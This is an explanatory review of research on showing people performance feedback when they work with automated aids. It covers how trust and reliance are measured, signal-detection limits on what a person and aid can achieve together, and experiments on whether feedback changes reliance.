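# Performance feedback to people working with automated partners, and its effects on reliance and learning

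## What performance feedback is and how reliance is measured

Performance feedback is information, given during or after a task, about how well the task went by some objective measure, such as the share of correct decisions or a driver's distance from the car in front. People who work with an automated partner, a machine or AI system that advises, warns or acts alongside them, must judge how good the partner is and when to go along with it. This applies to an inspector with a fault detector, a driver with a steering assistant and a clerk with a chatbot. Feedback could help them make these judgements, but whether it does has proved hard to establish, partly because it is difficult to say what good reliance would be.

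Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, simulated an inspector's job. Eighty students at Tel Aviv University looked at pictures of vertical bars, with each picture representing a product. Faulty and intact products differed in the average length of their bars, but the two ranges overlapped, so nobody could sort them perfectly. The experimenters had set the difficulty so that a person working alone would be right about 80% of the time. One second after each picture appeared, an automated aid showed a red bar with the words "Sort out" or a green bar with the word "Pass". The aid was right 90% of the time for some students and 70% of the time for others. The student then clicked on a decision, gaining ten points if it was correct and losing ten if it was not. After each decision, half the students saw a message saying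 "you were right" or "you were wrong".

### Whose performance, when, and in what form

The message in this experiment is based on a decision that the student made after seeing the aid's cue, so it reflects the pair's performance, not just the student's. Because there are only two possible answers, the student can work out whether the aid was right about that product. For example, a student who overruled the aid and was wrong knows that the aid was right. The message doesn't show how the student would have done alone on the same product, and Wiczorek and Meyer needed a separate block of trials without the aid to measure unaided performance.

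In some studies of alarms, users are told whether the alarm was correct rather than whether they were. In others, they get no message and find out by checking the underlying data or watching what happens next. Feedback can therefore be about the person, the automated partner or the pair, and an experiment that gives one kind does not necessarily give the others.

The timing of feedback also varies. A display can run continuously, as in the driving simulator study *Information, assessment, or decision* (Picco, Stuiver and colleagues, 2025), where a corner of the dashboard showed feedback on speed and following distance throughout the drive. Feedback can also follow each decision, as in the inspection task, or come as a summary, which Wiczorek and Meyer consider closer to many real workplaces. The trial in *In-Vehicle Feedback With or Without Parent Communication Training and Teenage Driving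 Behaviors* combined several of these approaches. Teenagers heard an alert as soon as they braked hard, accelerated suddenly or drove above 75 miles per hour. They also got a notice after any trip in which they had exceeded the posted limit by more than 10 miles per hour, could look through a log of each trip, and received a report every two weeks.

Feedback can give the right answer, a score or a comparison. Feedback that reveals the right answer or the result after each decision is called outcome feedback. In one experiment in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) added a score to outcome feedback. After each decision, participants saw "Correct!" or "Incorrect!", five points gained or lost, and a running total. A comparison would show two scores side by side, such as the inspector's 80% and the aid's 90%. Picco and colleagues varied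 how much the display interpreted the measurement for the driver. One version showed only the number, another a thumbs up or thumbs down, and a third an instruction such as "slow down". The thumb turned down when the driver exceeded the speed limit by 5.4 km/h or followed the vehicle ahead at less than 1.2 seconds. An instruction is a borderline case of feedback, since it tells drivers what to do next as well as how they are doing.

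Two other kinds of information often appear on the same screens. In Bartlett and McCarley's first experiment the participants sorted speckled images into mostly blue and mostly orange, and on each aided trial they first saw a line such as "Aid judges: Orange 2.14". The number was a confidence display: a higher value meant that the aid was more likely to be correct on this image. It came before the decision, from the aid, with no check against the truth. The "Correct!" that followed the decision was performance feedback. (The participants had also read beforehand that the aid was right 93% of the time on average, which is a track record, supplied as part of the instructions.)

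*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes two separate ways a confidence display can fail. The stated confidence may not match the actual rate of correct answers, or it may not be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If an aid is right 90% of the time and displays "90% sure" for every case, its confidence matches its accuracy but doesn't help people spot its errors.

Explanations give people information about how a system reached its answer or why they should believe it. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person check the answer. If an AI system reports that a maze has a way out and draws the path, a person can check the answer by tracing the path, but if it calls a film review positive and highlights the cheerful phrases, the person still has to read the review. In the experiment reported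 in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, showing how the automation reasoned helped people use it more accurately, while showing its confidence did not.

### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a partner will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of following the partner's output or leaving the task to it. Self-confidence is a person's belief in their ability to do the task unaided, and according to one influential account, people weigh it against trust when deciding whether to rely on the partner. Calibration is how closely trust, or reliance, matches how good the partner is.

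Misuse is relying on an automated partner more than its performance warrants. In Lee and See's example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene after the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Disuse is relying on a partner less than its performance warrants, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

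Alarm researchers use "reliance" in a narrower sense. Wiczorek and Meyer use "compliance" for acting when the alarm sounds and "reliance" for holding back when it is silent. *How Can I Trust You?* describes relying on a car's automation, which steers and watches the road, as keeping it switched on and monitoring it less. The broad sense of "reliance" covers all of these behaviors.

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people to rate it. Wiczorek and Meyer used one question with five possible answers, from "not at all" to "very much". Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, had people use a slider to rate their agreement with the statement "I can trust the automated detection system". Such ratings can show whether trust went up or down, but they are weaker evidence of calibration, because nobody has established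 which point on a five-point scale suits an aid that is right 90% of the time. Self-confidence ratings are also hard to interpret, because people asked after an aided block how confident they were in their decisions may well be rating themselves and the aid together.

People's own opinions of how well their trust matches a system do not establish whether they rely on it appropriately. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea and found that those who thought their trust was well matched to their system also reported relying on it more. Rehman states that the survey had no independent evidence of how good the systems were, so the finding would look the same if many respondents trusted their systems too much.

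People's ratings of their trust in a system can also differ from how much they rely on it. Lee and See explain that someone may trust automation but not use it, for example because they lack the time to engage it or because the effort outweighs the benefit. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, add the opposite case, in which a person has little trust in a system but has to use it.

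Holland and colleagues found modest evidence that people's reliance on an aid can change while their reported trust in it does not. Participants judged whether an image was more blue or more orange, saw an aid's recommendation, and then gave a final answer, without being told who was right. Over six blocks of trials, the aid improved from 50% to 100% correct for one group and declined from 100% to 50% for the other. Trust ratings, taken every ten trials, stayed flat in both groups, but the first group tended to switch to the aid's answer more often as it improved, and the second less often as it got worse. Neither trend was statistically significant by itself, though the difference between them was. One possible explanation is that a poor aid contradicts people even when they have seen the image clearly, while a good one contradicts them mostly when they are unsure. Someone who gives way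 only when unsure would therefore follow a good aid more, without forming any opinion of it.

Behaviour itself can be counted in several ways. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of people taking AI advice and found little agreement on which count to use. The commonest are these:

| Measure | What it counts | Needs the right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final decisions that match the advice | No |
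| Switch fraction | First answers that the person changes after seeing the advice | No |
| Weight of advice | How far an estimate moves towards the advice | No |
| Over-reliance | Wrong advice that the person accepts | Yes |
| Under-reliance | Right advice that the person rejects | Yes |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches to right advice after a wrong first answer | Yes |
| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers that the person keeps against wrong advice | Yes |

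Agreement is the most misleading of these measures. Suppose that an inspector is right on 80% of products and an aid on 90%, and that their errors are unrelated. They will both be right on 72% of products and both wrong on 2%, so they will agree on 74% even if the inspector never looks at the aid. This is why 20 of the 22 studies used a procedure in which people answer first, see the advice and then answer again. However, Holland and colleagues suspect that committing to an answer beforehand may change how people see the advice, and many real aids show their output before the user has formed a view.

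### Two standards for appropriate reliance

The last four measures in the table judge reliance by whether each piece of advice was correct. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance, where it is appropriate to accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. They contrast it with strategy-graded reliance, where it is appropriate to accept advice when the person can expect the partner to do better than they would, and to reject it otherwise.

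Fok and Weld raise strong objections to the outcome standard. It can only be applied once the outcome is known, and a patient who consults the best doctor in the world but has an unlucky result would count as having relied inappropriately. The same choice can also be graded both ways. If an AI system recommends approving two identical loan applications and one borrower defaults, the loan officer who followed the advice relied appropriately in one case and inappropriately in the other. The standard can also hide large differences in results. Fok and Weld imagine two people, right 80% and 50% of the time, who work with an AI system that is right only 10% of the time but whose answers they can check perfectly. Both accept its correct answers and otherwise solve the problem themselves. Both have nearly perfect outcome-graded reliance, yet one is right 82% of the time and the other 55%.

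The strategy standard has its own difficulty, because someone must know what to expect of each partner and what information to base that expectation on. Past performance alone may justify always deferring to the better partner, but that policy can never beat that partner. To do better, a person has to use information about the case at hand. Experienced photographers, for example, leave the camera's automatic exposure on but override it in snow, where they know it errs. Similarly, a user who knows that a system seldom raises a false alarm may accept its alarms and check more carefully when it raises none. Fok and Weld concede that people who misjudge the two partners' relative accuracy may get worse results from a strategy that seems sensible.

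*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the recommendation, and treats the ability to tell situations apart separately. A person can therefore do worse than a perfectly rational decision-maker on the same task either by following recommendations too often or too rarely, or by following them in the wrong cases.

Outcome feedback is based on whether each decision turned out to be correct. An inspector who sensibly follows an aid that is 90% accurate on every product will therefore be told "you were wrong" after about one product in ten.

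### Sensitivity, and the best a pair can do

Percentages correct have a weakness as a measure of skill. If 95% of products are intact, an inspector who passes everything is right 95% of the time and finds no faults. Psychologists therefore prefer a measure called sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), which separates the ability to tell two kinds of case apart from any leaning towards one answer. It starts from two rates: hits (the share of faulty products that the inspector sorts out) and false alarms (the share of intact ones that the inspector sorts out). Then

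d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. In the inspection task, d′ is the distance between the centres of two overlapping bell curves, one for intact products and one for faulty ones, in units of their common spread. A value of 0 is guessing.

When the two kinds of case are equally common and the judge leans neither way, the hit rate equals the proportion correct and the false-alarm rate equals the proportion wrong. The formula then reduces to

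proportion correct = Φ(d′/2),

where Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve that lies below x. An aid that is right 70% of the time has a d′ of 1.05, an inspector who is right 80% of the time has 1.68, and an aid that is right 90% of the time has 2.56.

If the same inspector works with the better aid, and their errors are again unrelated, they disagree on 26% of products. The aid is right on 18% of all products and the inspector on the other 8%. If the inspector settles each disagreement by tossing a coin, the pair gets half of the 26% right, plus the 72% where both are right, for a total of 85%. Bartlett and McCarley include this coin-flip rule among their models of how people use aids, and its accuracy is the average of the two partners' accuracies. Following the aid on a random half of all products gives the same result. Each additional tenth of the products, chosen at random, on which the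 inspector follows the aid adds one percentage point, up to 90% for always following it. Following the aid half the time is therefore five percentage points less accurate here than always following it, though it may seem a prudent compromise.

Overruling the aid helps only if the inspector can tell which advice is wrong. After a "Sort out" from this aid, the odds are nine to one that the product is faulty, so the inspector should overrule it only when the bars themselves favour "intact" by more than nine to one. According to the formulas in *Calculating Optimal d′ for Aided Conditions*, an inspector who did this perfectly would score about 92%.

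The ceiling rises a little if the aid passes on the strength of its evidence as well as its verdict. Each partner then has a noisy reading of the product, and the pair decides on a weighted sum of the two. With weights a₁ and a₂, the centres of the combined curves lie a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ apart and their spread is √(a₁² + a₂²). The ratio of the two is largest when each reading counts in proportion to its owner's sensitivity, which gives

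d′ of the best possible pair = √(d₁² + d₂²).

For 1.68 and 2.56 this is 3.07, or about 94% correct. Someone who always knew which of the two partners was right would reach 98%, but the available evidence is not enough to know this every time. Even an ideal inspector will therefore accept some wrong advice and reject some right advice, so a study that counts every such case as over-reliance or under-reliance holds people to a standard nobody could meet.

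All of this depends on the inspector and the aid making independent errors. If both use the same bars and misjudge the same products, the second opinion adds less. Wiczorek and Meyer therefore advise pairing people with aids only when the two use different information or methods, and otherwise giving the job to whichever is better.

By the same formula, relying a little on an aid less sensitive than its user is not necessarily "misuse". Wiczorek and Meyer hold that students with the 70% aid should have ignored it because it was less sensitive than they were. But if errors were independent, that aid's yes-or-no advice alone could raise an 80% inspector to about 83%, provided the inspector gave it only the small weight it deserved.

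## The view that people need to see how well each partner performs

To rely on an automated aid appropriately, people have to know roughly how often it is right and how often they would be right without it. In many jobs, they learn neither. A product inspector, for example, may never learn that an item they passed was faulty, and once the aid is running, nobody records what the inspector would have decided alone. People then go by their impressions of themselves and of the machine. Those who favour performance feedback argue that these impressions are often wrong, and that people would rely on machines more sensibly if they could see how accurate they and the machine had been.

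Lee and See explain the reasoning behind this view in detail. Their advice to designers includes showing operators how the automation has performed and how that performance depends on the situation, and training them in how reliable to expect it to be. Seeing a system's record would help a person who overtrusts a poor system as much as a person who ignores a good one, and Lee and See were not trying to make people trust machines more.

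### How trust comes to match the automation, or fails to

Lee and See distinguish overtrust, where trust exceeds what the automation can do and leads to misuse, from distrust, where trust falls short of it and leads to disuse. They add two further measures because a person's trust can be right on average without following differences in performance. Resolution is how much trust differs between better and worse automation. If an aid improves from 50% to 100% correct and someone's trust rating rises only from 60 to 65 out of 100, their resolution is poor. Specificity is how closely trust matches the performance of a particular function of the system, or the system's performance at a particular moment. An aid that is right on 90% of all products might be right on 98% of one product line and only 60% of another, and an inspector who trusts it equally on both lacks specificity.

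People could in principle learn all this by working with the automation, but Lee and See explain that they often don't, because they tend not to use a system they distrust. They then see little of what it can do, so their distrust persists. This problem is more serious with some types of automation than others. An operator can ignore an aid that highlights possible targets and still see whether it picks the right ones, but can see how well a pump controller works only while it is running the pump.

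Overtrust can sustain itself too. People monitor a system less often when they trust it highly, so their trust may continue to grow even if the system occasionally fails. Two operators who start with slightly different levels of trust may therefore diverge until one leaves everything to the controller and the other works entirely by hand.

Trust also takes time to change. John Lee and Neville Moray studied this in the 1990s with a simulated pasteurisation plant, where operators could control the process themselves or leave it to automatic controllers. A fault reduced trust most at first and went on affecting it for some time afterwards. The simplest equation with this kind of lag is

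dT/dt = (C − T)/τ,

where T is the operator's trust, C is the level of trust that the controller currently deserves, and τ is a time constant. After a sudden change in the controller, about 37% of the gap between T and C remains after one time constant and 14% after two. An operator with a long time constant will keep relying on a controller well after it has begun to fail, and keep avoiding it well after someone has repaired it. According to Lee and See, Lee and Moray's own time-series equation accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' reliance.

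Feedback could help with both problems. Operators who never switch the controller on could still see its record. If a display showed drops in reliability as they happened, operators would depend less on slow experience to correct their view of the controller.

### Trust weighed against self-confidence

Whether people use automation depends on their confidence in doing the task themselves as well as their trust in the automation. In 1994 Lee and Moray reported that operators were more inclined to work by hand when their self-confidence was high and their trust low, and to use the automatic controller when their self-confidence was low. This suggests that people use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves. At least one later experiment found evidence against this rule, but it is a convenient way to work out where feedback should make a difference.

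If the task can be given to only one partner, it should go to the one that performs better. A person who follows this rule will choose the wrong partner whenever they are wrong about which one performs better. This can happen in four ways. The examples below simplify by treating trust and self-confidence as estimates of the percentage of correct decisions.

| True scores | What the person believes | Result | Score that would correct it |
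|---|---|---|---|
| Person 80%, aid 90% | Person 95%, aid 90% | Disuse, from overconfidence | The person's |
| Person 80%, aid 90% | Person 80%, aid 75% | Disuse, from distrust | The aid's |
| Person 80%, aid 70% | Person 80%, aid 85% | Misuse, from overtrust | The aid's |
| Person 80%, aid 70% | Person 65%, aid 70% | Misuse, from underconfidence | The person's |

Wiczorek and Meyer point out that people who rely too little on a good system may be overconfident, may trust it too little, or both. A supervisor who sees only that an inspector ignores a good aid can't tell which is the cause, and so doesn't know whether the inspector needs to see their own score, the aid's, or both.

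Showing only one score can make people's choices worse. Suppose the inspector is right 80% of the time and the aid 90%, but the inspector believes the figures are 95% and 97%. The inspector overrates both but still correctly relies on the aid. If a display then shows that the aid is right 90% of the time, the inspector will compare this with their own supposed 95% and start working alone. The rule therefore favours showing both scores, or at least checking what people believe about the score that the display leaves out.

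This argument has two limits. The rule treats reliance as a choice between partners, which suits a pump that only one of them can control at a time. It suits an inspector less well, since even a weaker aid's advice can deserve a little weight. The argument also assumes that people choose badly because they misjudge who is better (an error of appraisal), not because they know their partner is better and keep the task anyway (an error of intent).

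### How people judge without a record

Some evidence that people misjudge themselves and their machines comes from older experiments reviewed by Lee and See. In one, people had more confidence in their own ability than in automation based on their own behaviour that performed exactly as well. In others, people monitoring a highly reliable system while doing several other tasks often missed its failures, as did experienced pilots. When monitoring was the operators' only task, they caught almost all of the failures.

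In *Who is Helping Whom*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) compared people's impressions of an automated partner with a record of what it did. They recruited 36 students, five of them for a pilot, to play a version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks make onion soup and serve it before time runs out. Each student played 16 one-minute rounds with a series of AI partners that other researchers had trained to work with unfamiliar people. In one kitchen, each cook could make soup alone, although passing onions across a counter was more efficient. In the other, the layout restricted the cooks' movements, so they had to work together.

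After each round, the students rated six statements about the partnership from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, ratings averaged 3.33 for "My partner responded to my attempts to work with them" and 3.31 for "My partner attempted to work with me". Both averages were significantly above the neutral midpoint of 3.

The gameplay data were less favourable. Biswas and colleagues counted useful handovers, in which one cook's action made the other's possible and the object ended up in a served soup. For example, one cook might put an onion on the counter for the other to pick up and cook. Depending on the type of AI partner, teams averaged between 0.9 and 1.9 useful handovers per round in the kitchen where cooperation was optional, and between 7 and 12 in the one where it was necessary. Where cooperation was optional, the AI partners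 failed to take up between 70% and 98% of the handovers that students started.

The mismatch is real but milder than it may appear, because the ratings were only slightly favourable and students rated their partners as more responsive in the kitchen where the partners did respond more. The count is also an imperfect record of attempts to cooperate, because it treats an onion on the counter as an offer even if the student only wanted to free their hands. Still, partners that ignored at least seven offers in ten hardly deserved even a slightly favourable rating for responsiveness. Biswas and colleagues did not show students the counts, so their experiment supports the claim that people need a record but doesn't test whether they would use one well.

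People can also fail to notice when a partner improves. In Holland and colleagues' experiment, trust stayed flat while the aid got better. In a similar experiment at Dalhousie University, 53 people worked without feedback while their aid again improved from 50% to 100% correct. Their trust declined throughout, even though their own accuracy rose along with the aid's.

*Most people don't trust automation*, a blog post by one of the researchers, suggests that people who encounter a very poor aid soon stop considering its advice, and then become less and less likely to check whether it has improved. The post names the lack of performance feedback as a contributing cause. It can't be the whole explanation, because in the researchers' second experiment, 49 people who started with an aid that was right 70% of the time trusted it more as it improved, also without feedback. The lack of feedback may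 matter most to people who have already stopped considering an aid's advice, because they no longer gather evidence of their own. Neither experiment included a group that received feedback, so neither tested this directly.

### Three experiments with an algorithm that was right 70% of the time

In 2022, researchers at the University of New South Wales reported three experiments on what people do when they have better information about both partners. The researchers told psychology students exactly how accurate an algorithm was at judging images and gave them chances to learn their own accuracy. Students could judge the easier images almost perfectly but did little better than guessing on the harder ones, while the algorithm was right on 70% of both. The best strategy was therefore to ignore the algorithm on easier images and follow it on harder ones.

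The first experiment had two versions. Fifty-five students sorted mammograms into cancerous and normal, and 32 judged whether a field of moving dots was drifting left or right. They practised on easier images, with feedback after each one, and then took a test without feedback. In some blocks of the test, a cue from the algorithm appeared on half of the images, pointing to "cancer" or "left". Before these blocks, participants were reminded that the cue had a 70% chance of being correct.

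On easier images, the students got 89% of the mammograms and 92% of the dot displays right, and the cue made almost no difference. They could evidently overrule it when it was wrong. On harder images, the cue raised accuracy by 13 percentage points for mammograms and 4 points for dots. But accuracy with the cue was only about 60%, and the students would have reached 70% by always following it.

In the second experiment, 162 students chose when to consult the algorithm by pressing a key, which brought up a recommendation after one second. Half of the students practised only on easier dot displays, while the other half also practised on harder ones and saw how badly they did, with an average of 53% correct. Separately, half of the students received a summary after each block of the test, showing their percentage correct on easier and harder displays, how many times they had consulted the algorithm,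 and their scores from earlier blocks.

Students consulted the algorithm mainly when they needed it. Those who had practised on harder displays asked for the algorithm's advice on 40% of the harder displays in the test, compared with 30% for those who had not. Both groups asked on only 8% of the easier ones. The extra practice did not make students noticeably better at seeing the motion, so they may have benefited mainly by learning how much they needed help.

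The summaries had no overall effect on how often students consulted the algorithm. Among students who had practised on harder displays, those who saw summaries consulted it more often (on 27% of all displays against 21%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Among students who had practised only on easier displays, those who saw summaries consulted it significantly less often (15% against 24%). The researchers tentatively suggest that these students used the summaries to follow their own progress from block to block rather than to compare themselves with the algorithm.

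By a rough calculation, the students scored 78% overall, averaging 95% on the easier half of the displays and 61% on the harder half. By the same calculation, someone working without help who got 95% of the easier displays and 53% of the harder ones right would score 74%. Someone who always followed the algorithm would score 70%, and someone who followed it only on the harder displays would score between 82% and 83%. The students therefore did better than either partner alone, but achieved only about half of the improvement possible from following the algorithm only on the harder displays.

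In the third experiment, with 65 students, the researchers tried to close this gap. Everyone practised on both kinds of display, and the summaries now showed the algorithm's scores next to the student's own. Students could also earn a bonus that was hard to reach without the algorithm's help. About half also received a hint that they could get 70% of the harder displays right by using the algorithm for them. After each block, these students saw how much better or worse they would have done with this strategy.

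Students with the hint consulted the algorithm on 56% of harder displays and got 65% of those displays right, compared with 47% and 63% for students without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. Students with the hint scored above 65% on harder displays in more of the six blocks (4.2 against 3.3 on average), but the researchers advise caution about block-by-block comparisons. As the experiment went on, both groups consulted the algorithm more often on harder displays and about as often as before on easier ones.

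The Sydney researchers conclude that information about performance encouraged students to use the algorithm selectively. The experiments clearly show selective use but are weaker evidence of its cause. Every student in all three experiments knew that the algorithm was right 70% of the time, so there was no comparison group without that information. Students may have asked for help when they couldn't see which way the dots were moving, as people might with any adviser. In the third experiment, students consulted the algorithm more often than in the second, but they had seen the two scores side by side and also had a new bonus to aim for, and the researchers did not vary these separately.

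The practice on harder displays provides better evidence, because the researchers did vary it. Students who had seen for themselves that their accuracy was close to chance asked for more help, and only where they needed it. This fits the first row of the table above, in which people rely too little on an aid because they overrate themselves. The practice gave students both feedback after every display and a final score, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

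Stating the algorithm's accuracy may also have prepared students for its mistakes. The researchers looked at the 73 students in the second and third experiments who had asked for advice on at least one easier display within the first 20 trials, where they could probably see whether the advice was right. Some of them saw only mistakes. Many of these students still consulted the algorithm on harder displays afterwards, although early errors might have been expected to put them off, perhaps because they already expected it to be wrong 30% of the time. Confirming this would require a comparison with students who didn't know the figure.

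Students had reasons to decline help besides misjudging the algorithm. Consulting it took time, some may have wanted to improve at the task, and some told the researchers they wanted to compete against the algorithm.

### Whose performance to show, and how

A single score for the pair is the easiest to produce, since it requires only a record of results. But a student could do most of the work, finish with a good score and learn nothing from it about the partner. In the Overcooked experiment, teams with more useful handovers also earned more points when the cooks had to cooperate, with a correlation of 0.81, but the correlation was only 0.19 when cooperation was optional.

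A designer who wants to separate the partners' performance but has room for only one score must choose which partner's score to show. Sarter and Lu (2019), in *Feedback on system or operator performance*, compared these options with two groups of ten people. Both groups identified targets with the help of automation whose reliability changed during the task. One group received feedback on the automation's performance and the other on their own. The four scenarios differed in how much the reliability changed and for how long.

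People who saw the automation's performance updated their estimates of its reliability faster, especially when the changes in reliability were large and long-lasting. But the type of feedback did not affect their trust ratings or how well they did the task. Sarter and Lu take this to suggest that trust and performance are closely linked, and that both matter more for reliance than perceived reliability does.

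The groups were too small to reliably detect anything but very large effects on trust or performance. With ten people in each, a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 1.3 standard deviations.

There is also reason to expect little effect on performance even in a larger experiment. An operator who is right 80% of the time and learns that the automation has dropped from 95% to 85% should lower their estimate of it but keep relying on it, because it is still more accurate than they are. News about the automation should change who does the task only when it changes which of the two is more accurate, and people who see only the automation's score have to guess when that happens. Sarter and Lu had no group that saw both scores, so their experiment can't show whether seeing both would have worked better.

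The format of the information may also matter. Lee and See warn that making information available does not guarantee appropriate trust. They note that people assess risks differently when they see frequency counts and specific instances than when they see percentages without context, and suggest that displays may influence trust in the same way. An inspector might therefore respond differently to "wrong on 10 of the last 100 products" than to "90% accurate", though the two are equivalent.

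An average, however, doesn't show the circumstances in which the automation performs well or badly. Adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, may work smoothly for months and then encounter a situation it can't handle. A driver who has seen its excellent record could be less ready for this than one who hasn't.

Seppelt (2009), in *Supporting operator reliance on automation through continuous feedback*, a doctoral dissertation supervised by Lee, addresses this problem with displays that run throughout the drive. The displays used sights and sounds to show what the cruise control was doing and how this related to its operating limits, whereas Picco and colleagues' dashboard reported on the driver. The driver could follow the system as it approached a limit instead of waiting for it to fail. In Lee and See's terms, this attempts to improve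 the specificity of trust, so that trust rises and falls with the situation.

Seppelt used a quantitative model to predict how drivers' understanding of the system would affect failures in working with it, developed a method for deciding what the displays should contain, and assessed the benefits and drawbacks of showing them to drivers. Seppelt concluded in the dissertation that continuous feedback is a viable way to promote calibrated trust and reliance.

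A display of how close the cruise control is to its limits is a borderline case of performance feedback, because it shows the automation's present state and not how well it has done. Unlike a score, it may prompt the driver to take over before anything has gone wrong. But it works only if the designers know where the limits are and the system can measure how near it is to them. It also covers only one of the two partners, so a driver who sees the cruise control approaching its limit must still judge whether they would handle the situation any better.

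## The view that people keep control even when they know the scores

Some researchers doubt the assumption behind showing people the scores, that they would use the better partner if they knew which one it was. In several experiments, most people still preferred to go by their own judgement after learning that a machine had made far fewer errors than they had. If this is common, better information will solve only part of the problem, and designers will also have to deal with people's reasons for wanting to do the task themselves.

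### Appraisal errors and intent errors

*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce, 2002) identifies three mistakes people can make when they are free to choose whether to use automation. They may not realise that they have a choice, like a driver who doesn't know that the car has a steering assistant. They may misjudge how well each option would serve them, an appraisal error. Or they may knowingly choose the option with the worse expected result, which the researchers called an action error in this chapter and an intent error in later work.

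Suppose an inspector is right 80% of the time and has an aid that is right 90% of the time. Ignoring the aid is an appraisal error if the inspector believes their own accuracy is 95%, but an intent error if they accept both figures and ignore it anyway. Showing inspectors the scores could correct only the appraisal error.

To choose the better partner, a person has to know which one it is and be willing to act on that knowledge. Suppose that 50 of 100 inspectors know that the aid is better. Half of these 50, and half of the other 50, would use the aid if they knew it was better. Only 25 will then use it. Showing everyone the scores raises this to 50, and so does persuading everyone to act on what they know without showing the scores. Doing both raises it to 100. Feedback could double the use of a good aid and still leave half the inspectors working without it.

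Intent errors are hard to prove because a researcher has to know what the person believed when they made the choice. Someone who hears that the aid made fewer errors may still think they were unlucky or will improve with practice, which would be an appraisal error. An experiment can't fully rule this out if it reports the scores and records the choice without asking people how well they expect themselves and the aid to do.

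### Choosing whose decisions to be paid for

The best-known evidence comes from a series of experiments in *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory. Students looked at about 200 photographs of the terrain at Fort Sill, an army base in Oklahoma, each for about three-quarters of a second. About half contained a soldier, sometimes easy to see and sometimes well camouflaged. The students said whether a soldier was present and rated their confidence, and only then saw the result from a "contrast detector", which the experimenters described as a computer routine that scanned the picture for signs of a person.

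After the last photograph, the experimenters told some of the students how many errors the students and the detector had each made. The experimenters then offered every student 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct decision on ten randomly chosen trials. The students had to choose whether their own decisions or the detector's would count, and explain their choice in writing.

This choice is easier to judge than most forms of reliance because the students had to pick one set of decisions or the other, and the more accurate set would earn them more on average.

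Of the students who had learned that the detector was far more accurate than they were, 81% still chose their own decisions. In another 1999 experiment by Moes, Knox, Pierce and Beck, 67% of students chose to ignore an aid after hearing that it had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials. Dzindolet and colleagues also cite a 1996 study by Victor Riley, in which students preferred manual control even when it was clearly not the best strategy.

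These percentages show that many people don't act on the scores, but the scores may still have had an effect. A third of the students in the experiment by Moes and colleagues did choose the aid. Finding out how many of them chose it because of the feedback would require a comparison with students who had worked with the same aid and received no feedback.

The students also had little to lose. A student who was right 80% of the time could expect to earn $4.00 from their own decisions and $4.50 from those of a detector that was right 90% of the time. Even a student who had guessed throughout, working with a perfect detector, would give up only $2.50 on average. A mild wish to be paid for one's own work could outweigh 50 cents, and acting on that wish would be a mistake only if the coupons were all that mattered. The choice is easier to call an error when it harms other people, such as customers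 who receive faulty products because an inspector was too proud to rely on a detector. But the coupon experiments can't show how people would choose in that situation.

Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) compared machine aids with human ones in three visual detection experiments with nearly 275 students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. Again, the students tended to rely on themselves. They favoured machine aids over human ones in their questionnaire answers, but in practice they were more likely to disuse a machine aid than a human one.

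The researchers explain this mismatch with a "perfect automation" schema, an expectation that machines hardly ever make mistakes. The 2001 report gives some evidence for it. Before starting, students who were going to see the detector's verdicts predicted that it would make about 14 errors on 200 photographs, while students who were going to see a previous participant's answers predicted about 46. Both groups had been warned in the instructions that their aid was not perfect. A detector that then made 20 errors would disappoint someone who had expected 14, even if they had made 40 errors themselves.

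### Hiring professionals and a formula

Students working for cafeteria coupons may behave differently from people making decisions familiar from their jobs. In *Does Feedback Increase Decision Aid Use Among Hiring Professionals?*, Thiele, Jackson and colleagues (2020) recruited 900 working people through online panels. All had at least two years of hiring experience, and the median was five. Each participant considered 20 pairs of job candidates and saw each candidate's rank on a cognitive ability test, a conscientiousness test and an unstructured interview.

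Participants could use a formula that gave each of the three scores a fixed weight. The display showed the weighted scores, so participants only had to add them to get the formula's prediction. They then predicted how well each of two candidates would perform compared with other employees, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and chose which one to hire.

The experimenters randomly assigned participants to see the percentage-point errors in their own predictions, in the formula's predictions, in both, or in neither. They expected each kind of feedback to increase use of the formula, and both together to increase it most, because people who saw both could tell which was more accurate.

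Neither feedback on people's own predictions (p = 0.49) nor feedback on the formula's predictions (p = 0.71) significantly affected how often participants hired the candidate that the formula favoured. Neither kind significantly affected how close their predictions were to the formula's (p = 0.42 and p = 0.55), and seeing both had no extra effect. Over the 20 decisions, the predictions of people who received no feedback on their own accuracy drifted away from the formula's, while those of people who received it did not. Thiele and colleagues describe the effect of feedback on this drift as close to zero.

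The experiment had 900 participants, so a sizeable effect would probably have shown up. However, matching the formula's choice is a poor measure of using it. In the researchers' example, one candidate ranked at the 86th, 59th and 98th percentiles on the three measures and the other at the 73rd, 55th and 19th. The first is ahead on all three, so a participant who never looked at the formula would still agree with it. The gap between people's predictions and the formula's is a more sensitive measure, but it showed no benefit from feedback either.

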